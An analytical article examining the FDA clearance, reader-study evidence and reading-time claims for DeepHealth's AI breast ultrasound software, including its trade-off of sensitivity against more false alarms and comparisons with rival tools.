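In the announcement, Niccolò Stefani, who leads DeepHealth's clinical AI business, also said that with the new product the company supports women across more "screening and diagnostic pathways", including those with dense breasts and others who may need supplemental imaging. Stefani was talking about the whole product range, which includes mammography software, and women with dense breasts have diagnostic ultrasounds too. But a clinic could easily buy the software for its screening program by mistake, because supplemental ultrasound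 for dense breasts usually means screening and the announcement omits that the clearance is for diagnostic exams.

### Three patients

A woman with a lump is the simplest case if the sonographer finds a mass and saves two perpendicular views of it. Sometimes the scan shows only normal tissue where she feels the lump. She still has a diagnostic referral, but she arguably no longer has a lesion. If the software draws a box anyway, the radiologist has to recognize it as a false alarm, and there is no published figure for how common these false alarms are.

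The lesion analysis is not cleared for a 50-year-old with dense breasts and a normal mammogram whose screening ultrasound finds nothing, because she has neither a lesion nor a diagnostic referral. Most screening patients are like her, so using it on them anyway could produce many false findings. If the software wrongly boxed normal tissue in 5% of such exams (an invented figure), the clinic would get 50 draft reports describing a lesion for every 1,000 women without one. A radiologist could delete them all, but that would take time, and a few might lead to unnecessary follow-up scans or biopsies.

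If a patient's screening scan shows a mass, she would normally have a diagnostic exam next, and the clearance would cover that exam. Coverage is less certain when a clinic does both in one visit, because the sonographer may have saved the images before anyone decides that the exam has become diagnostic. Clinics that work this way need a rule for when staff may turn the analysis on.

The third patient has three masses in one breast, and the sonographer saves two views of each. "A single lesion" could mean that the software is cleared only for exams with one lesion, or that it may analyze several lesions one at a time. See-Mode's tests don't resolve this because they covered only one lesion per patient. Its thyroid indications refer to "nodules" without limiting their number, and its older brochure describes a breakdown of each lesion, so the company evidently meant its products to handle more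 than one. The phrase "a single lesion" may simply come from BU-CAD's indications, which also contain it.

With six images, the software also has to match the views that show the same mass. If it paired a view of one mass with a view of another, the draft could combine the smooth margin of a benign lump with the size of a cancer. Describing the lesions by hand is safer unless DeepHealth confirms in writing that the software handles more than one.

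### Does clearance show that patients benefit?

The main criticism of the 510(k) route is that equivalence to an older product does not prove that a new one helps patients, since the older product may never have been shown to help them either. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has pointed out that prospective trials of medical AI, which follow patients forward in time, are still relatively rare. Most imaging models are trained only on past cases.

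This type of software has to do more than resemble its predicate. See-Mode had to show that radiologists read better with the software, and a useless product should fail that test. The holds Carey describes suggest that FDA reviewers examine the tests closely.

This answers only part of the criticism. In See-Mode's study, radiologists read old images from patients whose diagnoses were already known, and their readings affected nobody's care. Such a study can show that they would have flagged more cancers, but not whether women get treatment earlier or live longer, or how many extra biopsies they have. A trial that measured those outcomes would need many more patients and several years, and the company might well have replaced the software by then. A reader study is a reasonable requirement for selling such a product, but the clearance doesn't prove that a hospital's patients will do better.

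### The proposal to exempt such software from review

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai, through the consultancy Rubrum Advising, petitioned the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for much of the AI software used in radiology. The petition covered four types of device, including DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound's type. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that, under the proposal, a company with an earlier clearance could have met post-market requirements instead of filing again for new capabilities.

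See-Mode already held a clearance for its thyroid software under the same regulation and product code. Under the petition's terms, it could probably have sold the breast software without a new FDA review, and there would have been no public 510(k) summary showing the fall in specificity.

Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, and it blamed regulation for this gap. Most of the at least 45 comments the FDA received opposed the petition to exempt certain devices from premarket review. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, defended the existing process. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket* quotes the coalition as saying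 that review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients".

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the agency reasoned that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next product competently, because each use needs its own data, test methods and clinical expertise. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring its software after sale. Al-Faruque (2026) adds in *This Week at FDA* that the agency did not believe it could legally grant the exemption.

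The petition had also argued that radiologists readily notice changes in how such software performs because they see the images too. The FDA replied that with screening mammograms, for example, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The same problem arises with breast ultrasound, where a radiologist can see that a box is on the wrong tissue but may not know for months whether a category 3 rating was right.

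The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. These would speed up planned updates to a cleared product, but the FDA would still review the plan first.

### Software that writes reports

The FDA reviewed DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound as an ordinary 510(k), even though the software drafts reports. The software had a predicate for its lesion analysis, and the thyroid software had already combined this kind of analysis with a structured report. See-Mode tested the parts that supply the report's content, but it gives no figure for how often a complete draft was correct.

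The chest X-ray tools from Aidoc and Cognita, which have breakthrough designations, are meant to do much more. Aidoc's tool would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) identifies the tool as First Read. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that it had also received a breakthrough designation, for software built on a foundation model, which is a large, general-purpose AI model (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft*, 2026).

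A breakthrough designation does not permit sales, and the product still has to meet the usual standard for clearance or approval. The FDA's decision on DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound is a limited guide to how it will judge tools that report roughly 100 findings. See-Mode could test its tool on five descriptors and a category for a single lesion. A tool that reports roughly 100 findings can also leave one out, include contradictory findings or describe something that isn't there, and its maker will need tests that catch all of these errors.

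## Judging whether it helps radiologists find cancer

The software probably helps radiologists find cancer, but with more false alarms. In See-Mode's reader study, radiologists flagged about 94 of every 100 cancers with the software and 86 without it. They also wrongly flagged about 46 of every 100 benign lesions, up from 42. The study's main score rose sharply, but most of that rise came from better boxes around the lesions, which matter less to a patient than the biopsy decision.

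### How See-Mode ran the reader study

Sixteen US board-certified radiologists read 589 cases twice, a month apart, once with the software's output and once without it. Each case was one patient with one lesion, and 290 of the lesions were cancers and 299 were benign. The images came from nine US institutions.

Because the same radiologists read the same cases both ways, the difference can't come from one group having better readers or easier cases. The month between readings was meant to let the radiologists forget the cases.

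According to See-Mode's FDA summary, four of the radiologists had been certified for three years or less, and five for 11 years or more. The summary doesn't give the number who specialize in breast imaging. These specialists might have less to gain from the software than general radiologists.

Lesions were confirmed as cancer by biopsy, and as benign by biopsy or two years of follow-up. This standard is reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the ultrasound. The correct box around a lesion, its descriptors and its BI-RADS category are matters of opinion, so See-Mode took them from its panel of expert radiologists.

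### How the study scored a box

The radiologists had to draw a box around the lesion and rate how suspicious it looked. See-Mode compared each radiologist's box with the experts' box using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose the experts drew a box 20 mm wide and 10 mm tall, and a radiologist drew one the same size but 4 mm too far to the right. Each box has an area of 200 mm². They share 16 × 10 = 160 mm² and together cover 200 + 200 − 160 = 240 mm², so the IoU is 160/240, or 0.67. See-Mode's main analysis required an IoU above 0.5, so the radiologist's box passes.

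Another radiologist centers the box but leaves 3 mm of extra room on every side. The box is then 26 × 16 mm, or 416 mm², and the IoU is 200/416, or 0.48. The box fails even though it contains the whole lesion. For a small lesion of 8 × 6 mm, a box with 1.5 mm of extra room on each side also fails.

### Ordinary AUC and LROC

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the radiologists' suspicion ratings separate cancers from benign lesions. It is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

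LROC also requires the radiologist to have put the box in the right place. Suppose a radiologist rates a cancer 4C and a benign lesion 3, but draws too large a box around the cancer. The pair counts as correct for ordinary AUC but as a failure for LROC, even though in a clinic the patient would have had a biopsy regardless of the box's size.

### The results

The table gives averages across the 16 radiologists, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

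| Measure | Without the software | With the software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LROC AUC, IoU above 0.5 (main measure) | 0.824 (0.781 to 0.867) | 0.897 (0.874 to 0.919) | +0.073 (0.032 to 0.113) |
| Ordinary AUC | 0.893 (0.871 to 0.914) | 0.909 (0.888 to 0.930) | +0.016 (0.007 to 0.025) |
| All lesions located | 93.3% (87.0 to 97.0) | 98.7% (97.9 to 99.4) | +5.4 points (1.7 to 11.8) |
| Cancers located | 92.1% (87.1 to 95.5) | 98.7% (97.5 to 99.6) | +6.6 points (3.3 to 11.6) |
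| Benign lesions located | 94.5% (86.5 to 98.9) | 98.7% (97.5 to 99.6) | +4.2 points (−0.3 to 12.2) |
| Sensitivity | Not published | Not published | +8.0 points (4.6 to 12.9) |
| Specificity | Not published | Not published | −4.4 points (−8.1 to −0.9) |

See-Mode says all 16 radiologists improved, apparently on the main measure. The fall in specificity, which the press release omits, is also unlikely to be due to chance, because its confidence interval excludes zero.

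The release's "greater than 98% accuracy" in locating lesions is less impressive next to the 93.3% the radiologists achieved without help. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Software from DeepHealth* (Hall, 2026) made the figure easier to misread by calling it "sensitivity for localizing breast lesions".

### Why the main score rose so much

With the software, the radiologists' LROC score rose by 0.073, but their ordinary AUC rose by only 0.016. The AUC gain is a real but small improvement in judging cancer. Given 1,000 pairs of cases, each with one cancer and one non-cancer, the radiologists would have ranked 893 pairs correctly without the software and 909 with it.

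Better boxes account for most of the rest. If a radiologist is equally likely to misplace the box on an obvious cancer and a subtle one, the LROC score should be about the ordinary AUC multiplied by the share of cancers located:

- Without the software: 0.893 × 0.921 = 0.822 (See-Mode reports 0.824)
- With the software: 0.909 × 0.987 = 0.897 (See-Mode reports 0.897)

The match is close enough to separate the two effects. If only the boxes had improved, the score would have risen to 0.893 × 0.987 = 0.881, achieving about four-fifths of the actual gain.

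See-Mode also reports LROC results for stricter IoU thresholds. The gain grows to 0.094 at 0.6 and 0.135 at 0.7, then shrinks to 0.104 at 0.8. See-Mode takes these results as support for the software. They show that the boxes became tighter, but a tighter box rarely changes what happens to a patient, because the sonographer has usually centered the lesion in the image and measured it before the radiologist opens the exam, and the radiologist reports its position in words.

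A misplaced box matters more when the radiologist has mistaken other tissue for the lesion. Some of the failures without the software may have been mistakes of this kind, and in those cases the software could prevent a missed cancer. See-Mode doesn't separate these mistakes from loosely drawn boxes. A lenient threshold, such as any overlap, would separate them, but the lowest threshold reported is 0.5.

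Each radiologist read 589 cases, so the wide confidence interval without the software, 87% to 97%, probably means that a few drew much looser boxes than the others. With the software, they could accept a ready-made box, and the interval narrowed to between 97.9% and 99.4%.

### The trade-off for 1,000 patients

See-Mode has published the changes in sensitivity and specificity but not the starting values. Those can be calculated from its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV), which it adjusted to a population where 10% of patients have cancer. The adjusted PPV was 18.7% without the software and 18.6% with it, and the adjusted NPV rose from 97.4% to 98.8%. The calculation below is not See-Mode's.

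Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. Let T be the number of cancers flagged and F the number of false alarms. Without the software, the PPV gives

T / (T + F) = 0.187, so F = 4.348T

The NPV of 97.4% means that cancers make up 2.6% of the unflagged patients, or 0.0267 for every benign case left unflagged:

100 − T = 0.0267 × (900 − F)

Putting the first result into the second gives

100 − T = 24.0 − 0.116T, so T = 86 and F = 374

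Sensitivity is therefore about 86%, and specificity is (900 − 374)/900, or about 58.5%. The same calculation with the other pair of values gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 54%.

| Among 1,000 patients | Without the software | With the software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 86 | 94 | +8 |
| Cancers not flagged | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| Benign cases flagged | 374 | 412 | +38 |
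| Benign cases not flagged | 526 | 488 | −38 |

These changes match the published ones except for rounding. A fall of exactly 4.4 points would mean 40 more false alarms rather than 38, or about five for each extra cancer. The confidence intervals run from 5 to 13 more cancers and from 8 to 73 more false alarms, so the ratio is uncertain.

The ratio of additional flagged cancers to additional false alarms also depends on how common cancer is among a clinic's patients. Per 1,000 exams, there would be four more flagged cancers and 42 more false alarms if 5% of patients had cancer, compared with 16 more flagged cancers and 35 more false alarms if 20% did.

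Among patients whose lesion is not flagged, about one in 38 would have cancer when the software is not used and about one in 83 when it is, so the result is more reassuring with the software. Among patients whose lesion is flagged, the chance of cancer is just below 19% with or without it.

An unflagged cancer may still be found later if it is rated category 3, because that rating brings the patient back in six months. See-Mode doesn't report how many of the unflagged cancers were rated category 3 and how many category 2.

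### Do the 8 points include better boxes?

The 8-point gain in sensitivity is hard to reconcile with a gain of only 0.016 in ordinary AUC. See-Mode may have counted a cancer as caught only when the box was also right. The rule makes a large difference, but the summary doesn't give it.

The AUC gives a rough check on the share of cancers caught, if the suspicion ratings for cancers and for benign lesions follow bell curves of the same width. Without the software, radiologists had an AUC of 0.893 and left 58.5% of benign lesions unflagged, so they should catch about 94% of cancers. The calculation from the predictive values gives 86%. With the software, the two estimates are 96% and 94%.

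Misplaced boxes would explain both gaps fairly well. Multiplying the share of cancers flagged by the share located gives about 86% without the software (94% × 92.1%) and about 95% with it (96% × 98.7%). If so, the share of cancers that radiologists rated as suspicious, wherever they drew the box, rose by only about 2 percentage points.

This is far from proof, because real ratings don't follow neat bell curves, and averaging 16 people with different thresholds also lowers the average sensitivity below what the average curve predicts. But a buyer should ask DeepHealth how many cancers the radiologists rated 4A or higher, regardless of the box. If the answer is two more per 100 instead of eight, the clinic would get about 20 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

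### Is the trade worth it?

See-Mode defends the result by pointing out that sensitivity rose nearly twice as much as specificity fell. It also argues that breast imaging prioritizes sensitivity because a missed cancer can delay diagnosis.

Comparing percentage points of sensitivity and specificity is a weak test because benign lesions far outnumber cancers in a clinic, so a point of specificity affects many more patients than a point of sensitivity. See-Mode's advantage in sensitivity is almost twice its disadvantage in specificity in percentage points, but at 10% cancer prevalence the disadvantage affects five times as many patients as the advantage.

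The argument from established practice is much better. BI-RADS recommends a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 2%, so radiologists already accept up to 49 benign biopsies to find one cancer. Of the 46 additional patients flagged with the software, eight, or about 17%, would have cancer. Even if the true gain were only two cancers, about 5% of the additional patients would have cancer, which is still above the 2% threshold.

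So the trade-off is defensible by the standards radiologists already use, but on this evidence the software wouldn't help a hospital lower the share of its breast biopsies that turn out to be benign. That share is between 60% and 80% in the US, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tool for breast ultrasound helps avoid unnecessary biopsies*. In the 1,000-patient example, about 81% of flagged patients have benign lesions with or without the software, but more patients are flagged with it.

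AI for breast ultrasound doesn't always strike this balance. Manisha Bahl told Hall (2026) about a study of a rival tool from Koios Medical in which specificity was 86% with the tool and 70% without it.

### How the radiologists' descriptions and categories changed

See-Mode also compared the radiologists' BI-RADS categories with the experts' choices. Positive agreement is how often the radiologists chose a category when the experts had chosen it, and negative agreement is how often they didn't choose it when the experts hadn't. The summary describes how these rates changed but gives no numbers.

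| Category | Positive agreement with the software | Negative agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stayed high | Rose |
| 3 | Fell | Rose |
| 4A and 4B | Changed little | Rose |
| 4C | Changed little | Fell |
| 5 | Rose substantially | Fell |

This is what a general shift toward higher categories would look like. Radiologists who choose a category less often will also choose it wrongly less often, which raises negative agreement for that category. A radiologist who never chose category 3 would score 100% on negative agreement for it. The rise in negative agreement for the lower categories therefore may not reflect the improved specificity that See-Mode infers from it.

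The change in category 3 matters most to patients, because an upgrade to 4A means a biopsy. Radiologists using the software more often upgraded lesions that the experts had put in category 3. Some of those lesions were presumably cancers, which would help explain the higher sensitivity. A table of each lesion's category with and without the software, next to its biopsy result, would show how many were cancers.

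The radiologists' accuracy on the descriptors hardly changed on average. It rose for eight of the 20 possible answers and fell for 12. The largest gain was 3.5 points, for lesions that are not parallel to the skin, and the largest loss was 4.8 points, for isoechoic lesions. Accuracy fell slightly for all five kinds of margin.

See-Mode writes that shape, orientation, echo pattern and posterior features met its acceptance criteria because at least one answer improved for each. That is a lenient standard for echo pattern, where four of the six answers got worse. See-Mode does not say that margin met the criteria, and apparently it did not.

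The radiologists also seem to have ignored some good suggestions. The software recognizes indistinct margins much better than they do, yet their accuracy on these was 55.6% without it and 55.3% with it.

See-Mode's thyroid software had a clearer effect. *AI assistant improves interpretation efficiency, consistency, and accuracy for thyroid ultrasound* (Monajemi, Louis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with 18 radiologists and 600 cases. Accuracy rose by 4 to 16 points for all five thyroid descriptors. The radiologists also agreed with each other on the TI-RADS level in 62.3% of cases, up from 53.9%.

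The breast summary has no comparable figure for agreement among the 16 radiologists, so it isn't clear whether the diagnoses became more consistent, as the boxes did. This is a gap in the evidence for the product, which was announced with a promise of greater standardization.

### Did the radiologists follow the software?

The radiologists described the lesions in much the same words as before but put them in higher categories. This suggests that many of them adopted the software's level of suspicion rather than seeing new features in the image. The software's own results also support this interpretation.

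In the standalone test of 972 cases, the software scored an LROC AUC of 0.901 (0.881 to 0.923), above the required 0.80. Its sensitivity was 94.7% (92.2% to 96.5%) and its specificity was 51.4% (47.2% to 55.6%). About 45% of the cases were cancers, so it missed roughly 23 of 437 cancers and flagged about 260 of 535 benign lesions.

| Measure | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the software | Software alone |
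|---|---|---|---|
| LROC AUC | 0.824 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Lesions located | 93.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Sensitivity | About 86% | About 94% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | About 58.5% | About 54% | 51.4% |
| PPV at 10% prevalence | 18.7% | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| NPV at 10% prevalence | 97.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

On every measure, the radiologists moved toward the software's result. See-Mode partly acknowledges this when it links the lower specificity to "the impact of false positive findings" on the readers' assessments. A study led by Victoria Mango found a similar pattern with a different tool. AuntMinnie's *AI bolsters lesion assessment on breast ultrasound* reports that readers' AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 with that tool, which scored 0.88 by itself.

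The radiologists didn't simply copy the software. When they used it, their sensitivity moved almost all the way to the software's, but their specificity moved only about 60% of the way, so they probably overruled some of its false alarms. This comparison is approximate because the software's results include 383 cases that the radiologists never read.

Following the software helps when it is right, but when it misses a cancer, a radiologist who would have flagged that cancer unaided might accept the software's reassuring category. A net gain of eight cancers per 100 could mean eight gained and none lost, or 11 gained and three lost, and See-Mode doesn't report which. The difference matters to a clinic because the lost cancers would be ones its radiologists catch today.

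If radiologists drift toward the software's balance of missed cancers and false alarms, whoever sets the software's threshold also partly sets the radiologists' threshold. Some makers let users choose this balance. *Comparative Study of AI Modes in Ultrasound Diagnosis of Breast Lesions* describes Samsung's S-Detect, which has separate high-sensitivity and high-specificity modes. See-Mode's summary doesn't mention such a setting.

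### How far the results apply to a real clinic

Every case contained a lesion that a sonographer had already found and photographed. The results for "locating" lesions therefore measure how well the radiologists drew a box around that lesion, not how often the software would help someone notice a lesion in an image that everyone else thought was normal.

See-Mode's adjustment to a 10% cancer rate corrects the predictive values for the study's high share of cancers, but it assumes that a clinic's cancers and benign lesions are as difficult to read as the study's. See-Mode chose cases to cover a range of ages, lesion sizes and BI-RADS categories, and a clinic may see more obvious simple cysts than the study included. If 300 of the 900 benign cases were cysts that nobody would flag with or without the tool, the same 4.4-point fall in specificity among the other 600 would produce 26 extra false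 alarms instead of 40.

The mix of cases can also change how radiologists read. Those who notice that about half the cases are cancers may become quicker to flag the next one. This would affect readings both with and without the software, so it should distort the difference between them less than it distorts the unaided results. It might help explain why specificity was below 60% even without the software.

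*Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* describes a study with a more realistic mix of cases, in which 73 of 1,024 breasts had cancer. The system's developers told the ten radiologists that the set contained extra cancers but not how many. They also gave the radiologists each patient's age and the technologist's notes, such as where the patient felt a lump.

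See-Mode doesn't say in its summary what its radiologists knew about the patients. If they saw only the ultrasound images, they had less information than they would in a clinic, where a mammogram, an earlier scan or a second look with the probe can settle a doubtful case. With that information, the software might add less, but it could also do less harm because radiologists would have other grounds for dismissing a false alarm.

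See-Mode also doesn't report the order in which radiologists read the cases with and without AI. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read every case without AI first and with it two weeks later, so practice could have improved the second set of readings. A better design has half the radiologists start with the software. Few of See-Mode's readers would remember 589 lesions after a month, but they could easily get better at drawing tight boxes, which would affect the main score.

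See-Mode reports that the radiologists improved consistently across groups defined by age, race, lesion size, scanner and reader experience, but it gives no results for any group. The 972 patients in the standalone test included only about two American Indian or Alaska Native patients (0.2%) and about 14 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients (1.4%). The reader study used a subset of these 972, so it had too few patients from either group to show whether radiologists improved for them.

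Small lesions are better represented, with about 109 of the 972 lesions under 0.5 cm and another 304 between 0.5 and 1 cm. Results for these sizes would be useful because radiologists may need the most help with small cancers. The regulation that Innolitics reprints requires the product's labeling to summarize such subgroup analyses, so a buyer can ask DeepHealth for that summary.

### Whether the full study has been published

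Healthcare Dive noted in August that the full results were missing, and they still appear to be unpublished. DeepHealth's *Evidence* page lists the company's papers and conference presentations, including the thyroid study, but nothing on breast ultrasound. In the press release, which Imaging Technology News carried, the footnote for the figures reads "Data on file".

RadNet also claims in the release that it has "validated the effectiveness" of the software in live clinical settings under regulated research protocols. This could be stronger evidence than the reader study, because the radiologists would have been making decisions about real patients and would have had all the usual information. But RadNet hasn't disclosed how many patients took part, what it measured or what it found.

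## Judging the claim of 37% less reading time

The software probably speeds up reading in a test, but the 37% figure is not a sound basis for planning a clinic's staffing. DeepHealth has published the percentage without any reading times. In the closest published study, the rival tool BU-CAD cut reading time by a similar 40%, but that was only 12 seconds per exam, and physicians working without the software had to draw boxes and fill in a form by hand.

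### Where the figure comes from

In the announcement, Axente applies the 37% figure to lesion characterization, the step in which the software proposes descriptors. She gives no figure for time saved by the draft report, and for sonographers she mentions only "the aim of reducing overall exam time". Her footnote cites the reader study See-Mode sent to the FDA as the source of the 37%.

See-Mode's summary of that study, which the FDA published, gives no reading times and doesn't list time among the things measured. FDA reviewers may have seen the timings, but the clearance doesn't establish that they are accurate. RadNet (2026) repeated the figure on its second-quarter earnings call, where Kees Wesdorp, who runs its digital health business, attributed it to "our validation studies". He used the plural, so a second study may have contributed.

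A buyer therefore doesn't know:

- how many seconds or minutes a case took, with and without the software
- how much the saving varied among the 16 radiologists
- whether the clock kept running while they dictated or edited a report
- whether the radiologists working without the software had to enter by hand what it otherwise fills in.

According to its summary, See-Mode scored the radiologists' boxes, categories and descriptors in both readings. Radiologists had to produce all of these themselves when reading without the software, but could accept a ready-made set when reading with it. If the measured reading time included this work, some of the 37% reduction came from not having to draw boxes for scoring, which radiologists don't normally do in a clinic, although they do have to describe lesions there.

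### The BU-CAD study

The maker of BU-CAD, the product See-Mode used as its predicate, has published a full account of a similar test. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of physician performance using a concurrent-read artificial intelligence system*, had 14 radiologists and two breast surgeons read 172 cases, 65 of them cancers. In the first session, each physician read half the cases with BU-CAD and half without. At least five weeks later, they read the cases again with the halves swapped, so practice should have helped both kinds of reading about equally.

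The workstation timed each case automatically. A physician who was interrupted could press a key that stopped the study and shaded the screen. Before starting, everyone practiced on 20 other cases.

| Measure | Without BU-CAD | With BU-CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 30.2 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Range of the physicians' averages | 18.6 to 57.8 seconds | 9.2 to 40.9 seconds |
| LROC AUC | 0.758 | 0.829 |
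| Sensitivity | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Specificity | 24.1% | 30.7% |

The saving was 12.0 seconds (39.9%), with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 15.2 seconds, or about 29% to 50% of the unaided time. See-Mode's 37% has no confidence interval, but its study had the same number of readers, so the figure could easily be as uncertain.

The size of the reduction also depends on how the average is calculated. The median physician's time fell from 30.0 to 16.1 seconds, a cut of 46%. Leaving out 192 unusually long readings gives a cut of 40.9%. A company could honestly report any of these figures from the same experiment, which is one reason to ask how DeepHealth calculated its 37%.

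For each case without BU-CAD, a physician had to draw two boxes, enter a suspicion score from 0 to 100, choose a BI-RADS category and select five descriptors. With BU-CAD, all nine entries were already filled in, and the physician could accept or change them. The 12 seconds saved per case is only 1.3 seconds per entry, so data entry alone could account for the whole saving. Lai and colleagues didn't time data entry separately from reading the images, so the physicians may also have decided faster.

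The accuracy results are mildly encouraging. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, and the rise in specificity only just reached statistical significance, but the physicians worked faster without becoming less accurate overall. Lai and colleagues also published a breakdown of how readings of cancers changed, which See-Mode has not done. With BU-CAD, physicians corrected 37 wrong readings and changed eight correct readings to wrong ones.

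Readers' specificity rose with BU-CAD but fell with See-Mode's software, probably because their judgments moved toward those of the software they used. BU-CAD alone had a specificity of 55%, compared with 24% for its unaided readers, whereas See-Mode's software alone had a lower specificity than its readers.

TaiHao Medical, which makes BU-CAD, sponsored the study and employs four of its six authors.

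### Why clinic time differs from test time

Lai and colleagues gave each physician two images of one lesion, which a senior radiologist had picked as the most representative. They withheld earlier scans, mammograms and pathology reports. In a clinic, a radiologist has to look through all the saved images, open the mammogram, compare the lesion with last year's scan and read the referral. The software does little to shorten these tasks, so the same saving is a smaller share of the total time. If the tasks added 90 seconds to a 30-second reading, saving 12 seconds would cut the total time by 10% instead of 40%.

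An unfamiliar viewer can also distort the comparison. It slows all reading, but especially when readers have to draw boxes and work through menus, which makes the unaided reading look worse. A pause key keeps phone calls and questions out of the recorded time, but a radiologist who returns to a half-finished case has to work out what they had already checked. No patient is waiting for the result, so readers may accept a draft more quickly than if they had to sign it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, makes a similar point about accuracy gains in a study of Koios's tool, where physicians read without the live exam or the clinical context.

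Some of the differences could favor the software. BU-CAD's readers never dictated a report. If See-Mode's readers didn't either, the 37% leaves out the time a clinic could save because the findings are already typed into the template.

The 37% doesn't apply to exams without a lesion, because every case in the reader study contained one. A radiologist has much less to describe in a normal exam, so there is less time for the software to save. Wesdorp told investors that the software supports "all breast ultrasound exams, not just those with lesions", which goes further than the lesion analysis the FDA cleared.

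Reading time also depends on when physicians look at the software's output. See-Mode intends them to use it while they read the images, but they could instead read the images first and then open it. In AuntMinnie's *How should AI be used in breast ultrasound?*, a researcher named Barinov, whose team compared the two methods using Koios software, described simultaneous reading as slower. This seems surprising, because the other method adds checking the output to a full reading. The company's figure may not hold for a clinic that changes the order.

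### Timings for other breast imaging tools

Most other timings for ultrasound come from automated whole-breast scans, which produce far more images than a handheld exam. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight radiologists read scans of 120 women, half of them normal. With the software, they saved 25 seconds per case, twice as much as BU-CAD's readers, but only 16% of their reading time, because these scans take much longer to read. Sensitivity stayed at 84%.

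Other studies of automated scans found that reading time fell by about a third. *Ultrasound for Breast Cancer Screening in Resource-Limited Settings* cites a study with 18 radiologists that found a 32% reduction. AuntMinnie's *CAD software speeds up ABUS interpretations* reports a 33% reduction for a product from QView, which supplied funding and equipment for the study.

Some results from mammography are less favorable. *Can a Computer-Aided Mass Diagnosis Model Based on Perceptive Features* reports on six radiologists who timed themselves while judging masses. Only one became significantly faster, by 13 seconds per case, and three became very slightly slower. A study cited in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* found that reading took 19% longer with an older kind of mammography software, which marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check.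 Software can slow radiologists down if it gives them more things to check than it saves them from checking.

| Exam and tool | Readers | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld ultrasound, BU-CAD | 16 | 30.2 seconds | 18.1 seconds | 40% |
| Automated ultrasound, detection software | 8 | 158.3 seconds | 133.4 seconds | 16% |
| Mammography, diagnosis software | 6 | About 57 seconds | About 54 seconds | About 6% |

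All three rows come from tests, and there is less evidence from working clinics. DeepHealth's best example involves a reporting form for screening mammograms that replaces dictation with clickable fields and keypad shortcuts. *Radiologist-Industry Collaboration in Developing and Deploying an Efficient Clickable Reporting Tool* (Sinner, Greer and colleagues, 2025) compared about 15,700 exams read at 12 Arizona centers before the form was introduced with about 15,900 read afterward. Reading time fell by 16% (confidence interval 5% to 26%), and six of the nine radiologists became significantly faster.

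Sinner and colleagues measured the time between one signed report and the next, discarding intervals under five seconds or over five minutes. This method includes all the work of reading an exam, such as dictation and looking at earlier exams, but it also counts short interruptions as reading and drops the slowest cases. They compared times before and after the form changed, with no control group, so other changes over those two years could have contributed. Still, a better form apparently saved a useful amount of time on its own, and DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software also comes with a pre-filled form. A clinic might get part of the benefit from a better form without any image analysis.

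AuntMinnie's *AI nearly halves breast ultrasound reading time* describes a decision-support tool in use at Liberty Hospital in 2020. Patel, a physician who used the tool and reads breast images full time, estimated that it saved 20 to 30 seconds. The estimate didn't come from a controlled comparison, but it is in the same range as the test results.

RadNet has more recent experience with its thyroid software, which handles about 250,000 exams a year. Wesdorp said radiologists signed more than 90% of the software's drafts without changing them. If so, they spend little time editing, and RadNet hopes for the same with breast exams.

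The 90% figure shows that the drafts are convenient, not that they are accurate. In See-Mode's own test, the thyroid software disagreed with the experts' TI-RADS level for more than a third of nodules. Sonographers may correct some drafts before the radiologist sees them, but radiologists probably also sign some that they would have written differently, which saves time whether or not the drafts are right.

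Wesdorp estimated that automated draft reports in general bring productivity gains of 20% to 30% in reporting times, which is lower than 37%. His estimate was for four DeepHealth products used together: Reporting Pro, the image viewer, the clinical AI and the software that coordinates them. A clinic that buys only the breast software may gain less.

### Radiologist time and scanning time

None of these figures shows that a patient's appointment will be shorter, because they cover the reading and not the scan.

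RadNet's claim that scanning time falls by up to 30% is for the thyroid product. In AuntMinnie's *RadNet buys ultrasound AI developer See-Mode Technologies*, Howard Berger credits the reduction to automated detection and reporting but gives no times in minutes. Centers book in fixed slots, and cutting a 30-minute appointment by the full 30% would leave 21 minutes, just too long for a 20-minute slot. A room that moved from 30-minute to 20-minute slots could take 24 patients in eight hours instead of 16, but saving five minutes per patient might not add any appointments.

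The thyroid result may not carry over to the breast. A thyroid can have several nodules to measure and label, and automating that work could save a sonographer several minutes. In a breast exam, the sonographer may spend most of the time searching, which reading software doesn't speed up.

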